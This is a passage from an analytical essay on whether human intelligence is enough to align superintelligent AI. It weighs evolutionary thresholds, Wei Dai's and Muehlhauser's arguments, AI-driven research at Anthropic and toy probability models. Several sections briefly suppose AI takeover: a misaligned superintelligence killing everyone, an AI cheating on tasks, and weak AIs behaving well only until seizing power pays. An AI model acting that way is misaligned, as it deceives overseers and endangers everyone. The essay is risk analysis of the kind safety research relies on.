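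The 0.74 is in standard deviations of the predictor, not of IQ, so it does not mean that people gained 11 IQ points (0.74 × 15). *Inferring intelligence of ancient people based on modern genomic studies* used a predictor that explained about 5.2% of the variation in intelligence, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.23 with test scores. A rise of 0.74 in that predictor therefore implies a gain of about 2.5 points. The true change could be larger or smaller, because the variants the predictor misses may have shifted as well.

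Selection may also not have been acting on intelligence at all. Akbari and colleagues note that people in preliterate societies didn't take intelligence tests or go to school. The variants behind the rise also overlap heavily with those that now protect against traits related to type 2 diabetes, so selection could have been acting on metabolism. East Asian data and comparisons within families supported their result, but those checks were for years of schooling, and the family evidence was weak. They found no sign of selection on brain volume.

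An earlier analysis, *Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans*, found that genetic scores for cognitive traits stagnated or fell slightly between the Early Upper Palaeolithic and the arrival of farming, but it warns that such scores partly measure performance in Western schools. *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* (2026), an essay on the site Anthropology.net, reports that one writer took an early version of the Harvard study as proof that hunter-gatherers were less intelligent than farmers. The essay argues that family studies and tests of how well genetic scores carry over between populations undercut genetic explanations of racial differences in test scores. Using genetic scores to compare people ten thousand years apart is at least as risky as using them to compare living populations. The studies do not settle whether people have become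 more intelligent since farming began, but none suggests a change as large as the gap between humans and other apes.

Intelligence may instead have stopped rising because it reached a limit. Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* defends a version of this view, in which natural intelligence has two hard ceilings, one of them set by what keeps groups stable. But it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution took millions of years to reach the technology level and then hit a ceiling within a few thousand more. Selection might also have weakened without any ceiling, because everyone can copy an invention and the inventor's own children gain little extra from it. Which explanation is right hardly matters for the present argument, since a species that stopped just above the technology level is as close to it as one that has had no time to rise further. It would matter a great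 deal for intelligence amplification, which requires that intelligence can rise above H.

### Which condition came last

Modern humans have existed for about 300,000 years but began farming only about 10,000 years ago. The populations that started it had probably been capable of farming for a long time, and something other than individual intelligence probably changed. Europeans and East Asians descend from a common population that lived 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, as Reich explains in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview. Yet farming began independently in the Near East and in China within a few thousand years of each other. If individual intelligence had been the only thing missing, two separate populations would have had to reach the required level at almost the same time, which is unlikely.

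The climate is one candidate. In the same interview, Reich says that about 12,000 years ago the world entered a period of warmth and stability that is very unusual on a scale of two million years. Farmers depend on next year's weather resembling this year's, so people of any intelligence might have had to wait for a stable climate before they could farm.

This exposes a gap in the argument, which applies only to the last condition to be met. We can infer very little from the start of farming about when the earlier conditions were met. If a stable climate came last, intelligence may have passed its minimum long before farming, and the relevant row of the table could be the second or even the third. In the worst case, as much as a third of the rise since *Australopithecus* might have come after the minimum.

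Other candidates are language, population size and stored culture. In the short essay *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) calls human brain power arguably the chief factor limiting the rate at which civilisation develops. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich disagrees. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he attributes human success to a stock of knowledge that no individual could have worked out alone, rather than to raw IQ. He argues that large, well-connected groups, which he calls collective brains, build up more of this knowledge.

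On LessWrong, a supporter of the cultural view pointed out that an elephant has about 257 billion neurons and a human only around 100 billion, and that Einstein would have achieved nothing if wolves had raised him. The elephant example is weaker than it looks because most of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, and its cortex has about 5 billion, compared with roughly 15 billion in ours. The Einstein example is better because it shows that a brain capable of physics produces none without a culture to learn from. Another commenter thought modern science needed able individuals, dense populations, and paper and printing together. China around 1200 and the Mediterranean around the year 1 seemed to have nearly enough of all three, so a fairly small change in circumstances might have started modern science there.

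Culture can't be the whole explanation, however. Chimpanzees have traditions too, but with their present genes they will never build a civilisation. Some inherited difference must also have mattered, though it need not have been the ability to invent. A group keeps its knowledge only if most of its members can learn what their elders know and teach it to their children. If that was the hard part, a species could cross the threshold only once its typical members were intelligent enough, and having a few inventors would not have been sufficient.

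### The spread among living humans

"The human level" can mean the level of an average person or the much higher level of the most able people. Here, H is the level of the most able researchers. In the LessWrong commenter's version, the smartest members had to cross the threshold for technology, so H is just above it. If typical members had to cross it, the average person is just above the threshold, and H is higher by the full gap between the average person and the most able person alive, which is more than 90 points on the usual IQ scale.

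Population growth has raised H as well. Suppose about ten million people were alive when farming began. If the average has not changed since then, the highest scorer among them would have had an IQ of about 178 by today's standards, compared with about 195 among today's eight billion people. That gain of 17 points is nearly seven times the 2.5 points implied by the genetic predictor. Scores this high are extrapolations from the bell curve, so only the rough proportions matter. Better food and schooling have probably helped too. A LessWrong commenter argued that the average modern person must be some way past the threshold, because technology improves the conditions in which children grow up.

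People have long disagreed about how large the range of human intelligence is compared with the gap between humans and other animals. Yudkowsky has often drawn a scale that puts a village idiot and Einstein at almost the same point, with chimpanzees and mice far below. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* presents this view as initially convincing but then cites contrary evidence collected by the researcher Katja Grace. Chess programs took about fifty years to get from beating the worst human players to beating the best, which would be strange if all humans were nearly equal.

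Slate Star Codex also looked at brain size. In one sample of 46 men, brain volumes ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzee brains range from 275 to 500. The difference between the largest and smallest human brains in the sample was nearly as great as the difference between the smallest human brain and a large chimpanzee's. Brain size is a crude guide to intelligence, and chess is a poor test of general ability because human brains did not evolve to play it. Still, both examples make it hard to treat the range of human intelligence as a single point.

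Grace attributes the wide range to harmful mutations. Every generation adds some, selection removes them slowly, and people differ in how many they carry. You can easily make a machine worse by breaking a random part, but that doesn't mean you can improve it by adding one. On this view, people vary widely because there are many ways for a brain to work slightly less well, and H may be close to what the human design can do when little has gone wrong. We then couldn't judge from the width of the range how hard it is to go beyond H.

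### What being close to the line implies

Typical humans are probably not far above the minimum intelligence needed to start a technological civilisation, measured by the amount of evolution that separates them from it. H is also just above that minimum if the ability of the best minds was what mattered, and somewhat further above it if the hard part was the ability to learn and teach. Both distances could be larger if climate or population held civilisation back for hundreds of thousands of years.

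The LessWrong commenter who argued that humans are barely past the threshold added that being slightly above it may have far greater effects than being exactly on it. Humans have solved problems much harder than farming since they began planting wheat, so we cannot conclude from the evolutionary argument that they will fail at every such problem.

It also doesn't follow that humans will succeed at the next problem. H is near the technology level because history began to move faster than evolution as soon as a species reached that level. No similar reason ties H to the difficulty of a problem that the species meets thousands of years later. If the technology level is 100 on some scale and H is 105, a later problem might require 60, 104, 106 or 500, and the evolutionary argument gives no reason to think any of these more likely than another. The critical level C is the level required by such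 a problem, so the argument doesn't show whether C is above or below H, unless building and aligning an AI turn out to need much the same intelligence as earlier technology.

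## Whether building AI and aligning it need the same intelligence

Wei Dai's 2011 argument connects the critical level C to the human level H by comparing both with B, the intelligence needed to build a superintelligent AI of any kind. He offered it as a partial explanation of a feeling he had, that unenhanced researchers would probably fail to build an aligned AI even with unlimited money. Written out, it has four premises:

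1. There is a critical level C, below which the chance of building an aligned AI is negligible.
2. C is at least as high as B, because an aligned AI is still an AI.
3. Humans are at best barely intelligent enough to build a misaligned AI, so H is at most slightly above B.
4. It would be surprising if B and C turned out to be the same.

The conclusion is that H is probably below C. Dai didn't compare B and C in the post, but he wrote in the comments that building an aligned AI is surely at least as hard as building a misaligned one.

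Sufficiency requires only that C be no higher than H, not that B and C be the same. But if H is barely above B, C has to fall in the gap between them, and the narrower the gap, the more surprising that would be.

### What the word "barely" contributes

Put intelligence on a scale from 0 to 1 and fix B somewhere on it. Let "barely" mean that H is within a small distance *w* above B, with every position in that band equally likely. C can be anywhere from B to the top of the scale, again with every position equally likely. On average H is *w*/2 above B, and C has a range of 1 − B to fall in, so

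P(C ≤ H) = (*w*/2) / (1 − B).

With B = 0.3 and *w* = 0.05, the chance is 0.025 / 0.7, or about 3.6%. Even if H is at the top of its band, the chance is about 7%.

These values are invented, but they make it easy to see what happens as the band gets wider. The table keeps B at 0.3.

| Width of the band above B (*w*) | Chance that H is at least C |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.6% |
| 0.1 | 7.1% |
| 0.2 | 14% |
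| 0.4 | 29% |
| 0.7 | 50% |

In the last row, H can be anywhere above B, so "barely" no longer has an effect, and humans have an even chance.

We can get the same 50% without choosing a scale. Suppose H and two requirements are three independent draws from one distribution. Call the lower requirement B and the higher one C. H is equally likely to be the lowest, the middle or the highest of the three. If we then learn that H is above B, it can't be the lowest, so

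P(H above C | H above B) = (1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2.

The shape of the distribution makes no difference, because only the order matters. In this calculation B and C are practically certain to differ, as Dai expected, yet humans still have an even chance of meeting both requirements. So the fact that the two levels probably differ is not in itself a reason for pessimism, and nearly all the pessimism comes from the word "barely".

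Someone who is only fairly confident of "barely" should therefore be much less pessimistic. If they are 90% confident of it, and would otherwise put the chance at 50%, the probability that human intelligence is enough is 0.9 × 3.6% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 8%. At 50% confidence, it is about 27%.

The 3.6% estimate also depends on the assumption that C is no more likely to be just above B than far above it. If building an AI and aligning it take much the same understanding, C should be close to B. Suppose there is a 30% chance that anyone who can build an AI can also align it. Then the probability that human intelligence is enough is 30% + 0.7 × 3.6%, or about 33%, even if humans are barely above B. Whether the two tasks take the same understanding depends on how people build AI.

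### What scaling did to B and C

Dai gave no evidence for "barely" beyond how things seemed to him. A commenter replied that humans seem barely intelligent enough for many things, especially those just becoming possible. Powered flight was at the limit of what anyone could do in 1903, and within a few decades it was an industry. An apparent lack of intelligence may be a lack of knowledge, which is also the issue in the windmill dispute.

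We now have better evidence than in 2011. Developers have built modern AI largely by scaling, or training similar systems with more data and computing power. They choose a general design, and an automatic procedure then adjusts billions of numbers inside the system until its output improves. The work takes a lot of engineering skill, but nobody has to understand how the finished system reaches its answers. If the same method leads to superintelligence, B is lower than it seemed when people expected to need a series of theoretical breakthroughs. H would then be well above B, rather than "barely" above it. But nobody has built a superintelligent AI yet, so H could still be below B.

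A lower B makes sufficiency more likely only if C might be lower too. Suppose H is 0.5, people believe B is 0.45, and C is equally likely to be anywhere between B and 1. The chance that H is at least C is then 0.05 / 0.55, or 9%. If people learn that B is only 0.2, and C is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 1, the chance rises to 0.3 / 0.8, or 37.5%. But if B is lower because scaling has made AI easier to build without making it easier to align, C is still somewhere above 0.45 and the chance is still 9%. Dai's conclusion could therefore hold even if his premise that humans are barely intelligent enough to build AI is false.

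Scaling may even have raised C, since it is hard to set the goals of a system that nobody understands. In *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky compares AI developers to alchemists and says they understand the cognition inside current AIs far more poorly than NASA's physicists understood conditions in space. But a system trained on human writing learns a great deal about what people want, so its builders may not have to define human welfare in a formal language. That removes one difficulty people worried about in 2011, though the system still has to act on what it has learned. Scaling has weakened the case for "barely" much more than it has strengthened the case for sufficiency.

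### AI's share of the work

AI systems now also do part of the work of building AI. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, began publishing figures on this in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how computing power is allocated. It rates AI's share of the research on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from no AI involvement to AI working without any human involvement.

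Anthropic rated its own model, Claude, as having "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. In more than 90% of the work, AI at least did large chunks under close human direction, but it was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

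METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Employees using the company's best internal model estimated that they were about twelve times as productive as they would be unaided, but this estimate came from informal polls and interviews, and the measured speed-up is far smaller.

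Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

B can fall when AI takes over tasks that were too hard for people, but it doesn't fall much if AI takes over only tasks that people could already do. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If people still do the hardest steps, AI has so far saved them time more than it has lowered the ability they need. That could change quickly, since METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

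AI help could lower C too. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Carlsmith describes a route to solving alignment that especially emphasizes automated alignment research. A commenter under Dai's post suggested a similar approach in 2011. AIs with an IQ of 100 would help people work out a theory of alignment before anyone built AIs with an IQ of 150, which would then help with the step to 180.

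In one week of July 2026, safety work received about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the portion used for AI-driven research. As Raj notes, Anthropic warns that computing power is an imperfect measure of the effort that goes into safety, because safety research can take a lot of time without using much computing power.

AI help will probably lower B faster than C, because people can make full use of help only if they can check it. Researchers can use test scores to check whether a change makes a model more capable, but it is much harder to test whether a change would keep a superintelligence aligned before one exists. Anthropic also acknowledges that AI's growing role in the research could make increasingly capable systems harder for people to understand or control, which would raise C.

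Faster progress also leaves less time for alignment research. In the earlier example, researchers had 10,000 researcher-years and a 1 in 10,000 chance of success in each, which gave them a 63% chance overall. If progress along the whole path to superintelligence were 1.9 times as fast, they would complete only about 5,300 researcher-years, and their chance would fall to 41%. AI would have to make alignment research 1.9 times as productive to bring the chance back to 63%.

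### Muehlhauser's estimate, and rationality as a separate ability

In his 2013 post, Muehlhauser agreed with Dai that misaligned AI is strictly easier to build than aligned AI, but he doubted that aligned AI is beyond human ability. He thought that people with IQs between 130 and 170 could work it out in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right problems and were not racing against misaligned AI. By this estimate, C is well within the range of people now alive. The estimate is an informed guess, since he gave no derivation and described the post as quickly sketched thoughts.

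Muehlhauser's estimate assumes there is no race, so even if it is correct, it is little reassurance to anyone who expects human-level AI soon. One commenter, who thought human-level AI was about ten years away given reasonable funding, replied that if the estimate was right, MIRI was on the wrong track and should consider intelligence amplification.

If able people did fail in 50 to 150 years, Muehlhauser expected the cause to be a lack of rationality and philosophical skill. Rationality here means the ability to form beliefs that fit the evidence and choose actions that serve one's aims. He was not confident that either quality keeps improving with IQ above about 140. For example, he knew too many people with high IQs who would be happy with an AI that maximises Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Random noise scores about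 as high as anything can, so an AI with this goal might fill the world with noise.

He also mentioned the psychologist Keith Stanovich's research on how IQ and rationality can diverge. As a sign that the two may still rise together, he said that atheism continues to increase with IQ above 140. A reader could not find this in the study he cited. Muehlhauser replied that the study shows only that the most prestigious scientists are more atheistic than others. He thought for other reasons that they also have higher average IQs, but said that explaining all his reasons would take many hours. None of this evidence measures how rationality changes with IQ at the top of the range.

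The two abilities are probably not independent either. Another commenter suggested that a high IQ makes rationality easier to learn but doesn't make people rational by itself. In the commenter's view, a pill that added 50 points to everyone's IQ would not make the world more rational, but people who had taken it would do better in a course on rationality. A virus that lowered everyone's IQ to 80 would make such a course hopeless.

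Muehlhauser's doubt affects how anyone would try to raise H, but not the definitions, since H already includes whatever ability matters for the research. If the best researchers have enough raw reasoning power but too little judgement, selecting embryos for high test scores would add more of what they already have. Training might do more good and would take much less time. Muehlhauser reported that the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning skills, planned to find out how much people could improve through training, but needed to grow a lot first.

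### Why more able builders could be more dangerous

Dai's upside-down U, in which the risk of accidentally building a misaligned AI rises and then falls with the builders' intelligence, comes from multiplying two chances:

risk = (chance that they can build a superintelligence) × (chance that it is misaligned if they do).

The chance of being able to build a superintelligence rises with intelligence, while the chance that it is misaligned falls. In the invented example below, both follow the same kind of S-shaped curve. The chance of being able to build it rises above 50% at intelligence level 3, and the chance that it is misaligned falls below 50% at level 7.

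| Builders' level | Can build a superintelligence | It is aligned if they build it | Risk of a misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.2% | 12% |
| 3 | 50% | 2% | 49% |
| 5 | 88% | 12% | 78% |
| 7 | 98% | 50% | 49% |
| 9 | 99.8% | 88% | 12% |

Builders at level 3 are roughly where Dai thought humans were. Raising them to level 5 increases the chance that they can build an AI and align it from about 1% to about 10%, but it also increases the risk of a misaligned AI from 49% to 78%. In this example, amplification reduces the risk below its starting value only if it takes people past level 7, which means crossing the entire distance between the two midpoints.

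The table assumes that everyone who can build a superintelligence does so. Dai expected smarter people to be more careful, because they would see the danger more clearly and have less reason to skip safety work. Building aligned AI would seem less difficult to them relative to building misaligned AI. If more than about 37% of the teams at level 5 recognised that they were not ready and held back, the risk there would be lower than at level 3.

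Muehlhauser's doubt about IQ and rationality applies here because people need judgement to recognise that they aren't ready. Another commenter on Dai's post pointed out that getting very intelligent people to want to reduce AI risk is an alignment problem too, since they might decide to speed up AI instead. Under Muehlhauser's post, someone proposed asking how often a team that believes it has built an aligned AI is right. In the table, if both teams went ahead with equal confidence, a team at level 5 would be right 12% of the time and a team at level 9 would be right 88% of the time. The level 5 team would be more dangerous, but it couldn't tell that from its own confidence.

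### Having only one attempt

A misaligned superintelligence might prevent anyone from making a second attempt, for example by killing everyone. This raises C, because people who can solve a problem in twenty attempts may be far from able to solve it in one.

Suppose builders want a 90% chance of aligning an AI. A single attempt would need a 90% chance of success, but if they can survive their failures and make twenty independent attempts, each needs only an 11% chance. On the curve in the last table, 90% corresponds to about level 9.2 and 11% to about level 4.9. Having only one attempt therefore raises the required level by more than four steps, which is more than the distance between the two midpoints.

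B doesn't rise in the same way, because a failed attempt to build a superintelligence usually leaves its builders with a disappointing program and another chance. Capability research can continue by trial and error until it succeeds, but that success might end trial and error in alignment. This is probably the best reason to expect C to be well above B, though it isn't in Dai's post.

Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with space probes, which nobody can reach for repairs after launch. Engineers had designed the Viking 1 lander on Mars to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, an update meant to protect its battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could then receive no more updates, including one to correct the mistake. In 1993, NASA lost contact with another probe, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars.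 The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapour leaked past a valve, built up over eleven months in zero gravity and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics, had flown earlier probes and had tested this one, but no test on the ground reproduced eleven months in space.

Several researchers object that having a single critical attempt doesn't prevent people from learning earlier. Carlsmith, in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), points out that developers can still learn from failures that don't kill everyone. For instance, they might catch an AI attempting to take over and study what went wrong. He adds that humans sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones.

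Yudkowsky agrees that people can learn from weaker AIs, but he argues that the safe cases differ from the dangerous one precisely because they are safe. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they can be trusted with a billion, because they can work out when stealing is worthwhile. An AI too weak to take over may behave well for the same reason.

A commenter on his post observed that this disagreement is about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will carry over to a superintelligence. Suppose alignment involves twenty separate problems, and builders have a 95% chance of handling each one correctly when they first meet it. If all twenty first appear in a superintelligence, they have a 36% chance of getting everything right. If ten appear earlier, in weaker systems where mistakes can be corrected, the chance rises to 60%. If eighteen do, it is 90%. Yudkowsky's examples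 of space probes and forts show that even careful engineers can meet too few of their problems early, but we can't infer from them what share of alignment problems will appear in weaker AI systems.

It also matters how many failures are fatal. A misaligned AI might be incompetent at taking over, or it might cheat on its tasks without trying to seize power at all, and then its builders would get another attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, and a fraction *u* of the failures are fatal, the chance of succeeding before a fatal failure is

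*r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*) × *u*).

With *r* = 0.3, the chance is 30% if every failure is fatal, 46% if half are fatal, and 81% if one in ten is. The same builders could therefore be below C or well above it, depending on how often a misaligned superintelligence would leave people able to try again.

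## Indifference over one unknown and over pairs

Dai located C by comparing alignment with building AI in general. The most abstract version of the critical-threshold argument does not use that comparison. Someone who knows nothing about how hard alignment is gives every possibility the same probability, then works out in how many of them humans can succeed. The answer depends on what counts as a possibility and on the evidence that nobody has solved alignment yet.

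### The 2016 exchange

This version comes from the comments on Alex Mennen's LessWrong post of 17 August 2016, *Superintelligence via whole brain emulation*. Mennen asked what would happen if people learned to emulate brains before they could build a superintelligent AI from scratch. He thought they could probably make an emulation more intelligent without understanding it, by running many slightly altered copies, keeping the best performers and repeating the process. The danger was that the copies' values might change. One way to limit the damage would be to stop early, with minds somewhat more intelligent than humans and values still close to ours, and let those minds work out how to build an aligned AI. Mennen tentatively judged this route safer than building an AI from scratch.

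A commenter suggested embryo selection as a milder way to make the first emulations more intelligent, and worried, as Muehlhauser had, that people might gain intelligence without gaining rationality. Mennen expected more intelligent people to speed up alignment more than they would speed up AI research in general. The commenter preferred to talk about critical levels instead of speed, and thought IA was worth considering in the first place because H might be below C.

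Mennen answered that "humans cannot do it at all" is the most extreme in a range of claims, and no more plausible than the milder ones.

The commenter replied that there are probably a great many levels of intelligence above the human one, and that humans were not designed to build aligned AI. The commenter then asked why we should expect the problem's difficulty and human intelligence to fall within the narrow range that success seems to require.

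The commenter then compared two ways of applying the principle of indifference. If we consider only the possible critical levels, a level far above humans is no more plausible than the many lower ones, which is what the commenter took Mennen to be saying. But if we consider every possible pair of problem difficulty and intelligence, and are indifferent among the pairs, it would be "a rather fortunate coincidence" if human intelligence were enough. The commenter added in brackets that we already know humans do not far exceed the critical level, which rules out the pairs in which they do. The commenter concluded only that how plausible the threshold looks depends heavily on how we frame the issue.

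In his last reply, Mennen addressed only the opening question, saying he thought humans mostly lack time and attention. Nobody in the thread discussed the pairs further.

Mennen and the commenter were considering slightly different ranges. Mennen's covers the degree to which intelligence helps more with alignment than with AI in general, and "humans cannot do it at all" is a single point at the end of it. The commenter's covers positions of C, and the same claim includes every position above H. Someone who divides Mennen's range into ten equally likely hypotheses, with impossibility as the last, gives impossibility a probability of 10%, while someone who spreads the probability of C evenly over a scale with H a third of the way up gives it 67%. We can therefore infer little about how probable a claim is from the fact that it is the most extreme of its kind.

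### With human intelligence fixed

Neither Mennen nor the commenter calculated anything, so the calculations here are a reconstruction of what they said. Let intelligence run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level possible, and let C and H be points on that scale. This version does not use B.

In the first framing, H is fixed and only C is unknown. If C is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, the chance that it is no higher than H is simply the share of the scale that lies below H:

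P(C ≤ H) = H.

The probability that human intelligence is enough is 10% if H is 0.1 and 90% if H is 0.9. This framing is neither optimistic nor pessimistic without an estimate of where humans are on the scale.

### With both unknown

In the second framing, H is unknown too. Both positions are equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, and neither tells us anything about the other. Every pair then has a mirror image. If C is 0.3 and H is 0.7, humans are intelligent enough, but in the equally likely pair with C at 0.7 and H at 0.3 they aren't. Since exact ties have no probability on a continuous scale, human intelligence is enough in exactly half of the cases:

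P(C ≤ H) = 1/2.

The commenter's point that nothing designed humans to build aligned AI is a good reason to treat C and H as unrelated. But unrelated quantities give a 50% chance that human intelligence is enough, so it would not be a coincidence if it were. For someone who had put H at 0.1, moving to pairs would even raise the probability from 10% to 50%.

The two framings also assign the same probabilities to C. On a scale of 100 levels there are 10,000 pairs, and each level of C appears in 100 of them, so indifference over the pairs gives each level of C a probability of 1%, as before. The second framing changes only H, which was fixed in the first and is now spread over the whole scale.

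### Striking out the pairs where humans far exceed C

The "fortunate coincidence" must therefore come from the remark in brackets. To see how, let one die give C and another give H, and suppose that somebody would have solved alignment by now if H were higher than C at all. In this table, "short" means H is below C, "even" means they are equal, and "out" marks the pairs that the evidence rules out.

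| | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 3 | H = 4 | H = 5 | H = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | even | out | out | out | out | out |
| C = 2 | short | even | out | out | out | out |
| C = 3 | short | short | even | out | out | out |
| C = 4 | short | short | short | even | out | out |
| C = 5 | short | short | short | short | even | out |
| C = 6 | short | short | short | short | short | even |

Before the evidence, H is at least C in 21 of the 36 pairs, or 58%. This is more than half because ties count as successes, and they are common on such a coarse scale. The evidence rules out 15 pairs, all of them successes, which leaves 6 successes among 21 pairs, or 29%.

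The same thing happens in a single column. Suppose we know that H is 3. Then C is no higher than H in three of the six cases. Striking out C = 1 and C = 2 leaves four cases, and only one is a success, so the probability falls from 50% to 25% even when we count single values of C rather than pairs.

On the finer scale from 0 to 1, humans could be slightly above C without having solved the problem yet. The exclusion margin *m* is how far H may exceed C before the case counts as ruled out. Picture a square with H along the bottom and C up the side. The diagonal from the bottom left to the top right divides it into two triangles, each with an area of 1/2. Humans fall short in the upper triangle and are intelligent enough in the lower one. The exclusion cuts a smaller triangle with sides of length 1 − *m* out of the lower right corner, so all that remains of the lower triangle is a strip along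 the diagonal. Its area is

1/2 − (1 − *m*)² / 2 = *m* − *m*²/2.

The probability that human intelligence is enough is the strip's share of everything that is left:

P(C ≤ H | not excluded) = (*m* − *m*²/2) / (1/2 + *m* − *m*²/2).

For *m* = 0.05 this is 0.04875 / 0.54875, or about 9%. Counting pairs gives nearly the same answer. With 100 levels and gaps of 0 to 4 allowed, 100 + 99 + 98 + 97 + 96 = 490 successful pairs remain. Humans fall short in 4,950 pairs, so the successes are 490 out of 5,440, or about 9%.

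If H is fixed instead, the exclusion removes every position of C more than *m* below H. C can then be anywhere from H − *m* to 1, and humans are intelligent enough in a stretch of length *m*. As long as H is at least *m*, this gives

P(C ≤ H | not excluded) = *m* / (1 − H + *m*).

The table compares the two framings.

| | No exclusion | *m* = 0.1 | *m* = 0.05 | *m* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H fixed at 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
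| H fixed at 0.5 | 50% | 17% | 9% | 2% |
| H fixed at 0.9 | 90% | 50% | 33% | 9% |
| Pairs | 50% | 16% | 9% | 2% |

The row for pairs is almost identical to the row with H fixed at 0.5, so someone who simply assumed that humans are halfway up the scale would also reach the commenter's pessimistic conclusion after applying the exclusion. The commenter was right that success would be something of a coincidence under these assumptions, but the low figures come from the exclusion and from how much of the scale lies above humans. The choice between one unknown and two has little effect on them.

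### How much of the scale lies above humans

Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, call the human level of intelligence an evolutionary accident, "a small basecamp on a vast mountain side". Someone who takes this literally would put H low, perhaps at 0.1. The probability that humans are intelligent enough is then only 10%, and an exclusion margin of 0.05 halves it. For an optimist who puts H at 0.9, the same margin cuts the probability from 90% to 33%. The exclusion therefore lowers the probability most for people who place humans high on the scale, while people who place humans near the bottom are mostly pessimistic before applying it.

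A high ceiling on intelligence counts against humans only if C is about as likely to be near the ceiling as near the bottom. Indifference assumes this, but the mountain analogy doesn't support it, because we can't infer from the height of the summit how far up a particular problem is. If we extended the scale to include more intelligent minds that no one had considered before, H would be a smaller share of it, and the probability that humans can align an AI would fall, even though nothing about alignment or humans had changed. Stretching part of the scale would change the figures in a similar way.

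### What the pairs do add

The pairs do make one difference. When H is unknown too, the fact that alignment is unsolved is evidence about us as well as about the problem, whereas with H fixed it is evidence only about the problem. Similarly, if a student fails an exam that nobody else has taken, a sensible teacher would become somewhat more confident both that the exam is hard and that the student is weak.

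With *m* = 0.05, removing the excluded pairs lowers the average position of H from 0.5 to 0.35 and raises the average position of C from 0.5 to 0.65. Low positions of H lose few pairs, but high positions lose most of theirs, because a very intelligent species would already have solved most problems. A plain average of the fixed-H answers over all positions of H does not account for this difference and gives 15%, when the correct figure for the pairs is 9%.

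Whether unsolved alignment should lower our estimate of H depends on what else we know. We have plenty of evidence about how able humans are compared with chimpanzees, but much less about how much higher intelligence can go. Since H is a share of the whole scale, our ignorance about the top leaves H uncertain even if we know human abilities well.

With the same margin of 0.05, H is just above C in 9% of the surviving pairs and just below it in another 9%. In the remaining 82%, humans fall short by more than 0.05. It would therefore be as much of a coincidence for humans to be just below the critical level as just above it. When they fall short, the average gap is a third of the scale, so someone who accepts the 9% figure should not expect a small boost to human intelligence to be enough.

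### What sets the exclusion margin

The commenter said that humans do not "far" exceed the critical level but didn't say how far that is, and the answer depends heavily on this margin, *m*. Indifference over pairs gives 26% with *m* = 0.2 and 43% with *m* = 0.5. At *m* = 1, nothing is excluded and the probability is back to 50%. As *m* approaches 0, so does the probability, but the argument becomes nearly circular. A margin of zero assumes that humans would already have aligned an AI if they exceeded the critical level at all, so the lack of an aligned AI proves that they don't.

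A defensible margin has to be based on how much work people have done. Suppose, as in the earlier table of soft thresholds, that each step up the scale makes a researcher ten times as likely to succeed in a year. Let C be the level at which a researcher has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding in a year, and suppose people have put in 1,000 researcher-years so far.

Three steps above C, the chance of success per researcher-year is 1 in 1,000. People at that level would have a 37% chance of having failed so far, so their failure is unsurprising. Four steps above C, the chance per researcher-year is 1 in 100, and the probability of failing in all 1,000 researcher-years is about 0.004%. The evidence therefore rules out the fourth step but not the third. If the whole scale has 60 steps, *m* is 3/60, or 0.05, which again gives 9%.

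If people had done only ten researcher-years of serious work, the margin would be five steps, and the probability would rise to 14%. A hundredfold difference in past effort matters little here because this curve is so steep. On a gentler curve, where each step only doubles the chance, 1,000 researcher-years would leave a margin of about ten steps, and the probability would be 23%. All of these values are invented, including the number of steps in the scale. But choosing *m* requires a view on the slope of the curve and on how hard people have tried, so the argument is less abstract than it looks. Mennen's remark about time and attention suggests that he thought people had not tried hard enough to rule anything out.

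### The same form as the 2011 argument

With H fixed, the formula is the same as in Dai's argument, which gave a 9% chance that human intelligence is enough when H is 0.5 and B is 0.45. The exclusion with *m* = 0.05 also limits C to between 0.45 and 1, so it gives 9% too.

Both arguments set a lower bound on C slightly below H, which leaves far more room above H than between H and the bound. Dai argues that alignment cannot be very easy for humans because building any kind of AI is hard for them. The 2016 commenter argues that if alignment were very easy, humans would have solved it by now.

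The arguments can therefore fail separately. Scaling has made it harder to believe that humans are barely able to build AI, which weakens Dai's floor but not the other one. When both floors hold, only the higher one matters. With floors at 0.40 and 0.45, for example, the probability is still 9%. It would be a mistake to treat the 2011 and 2016 arguments as independent evidence and multiply their effects.

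### Whether ignorance supports any such number

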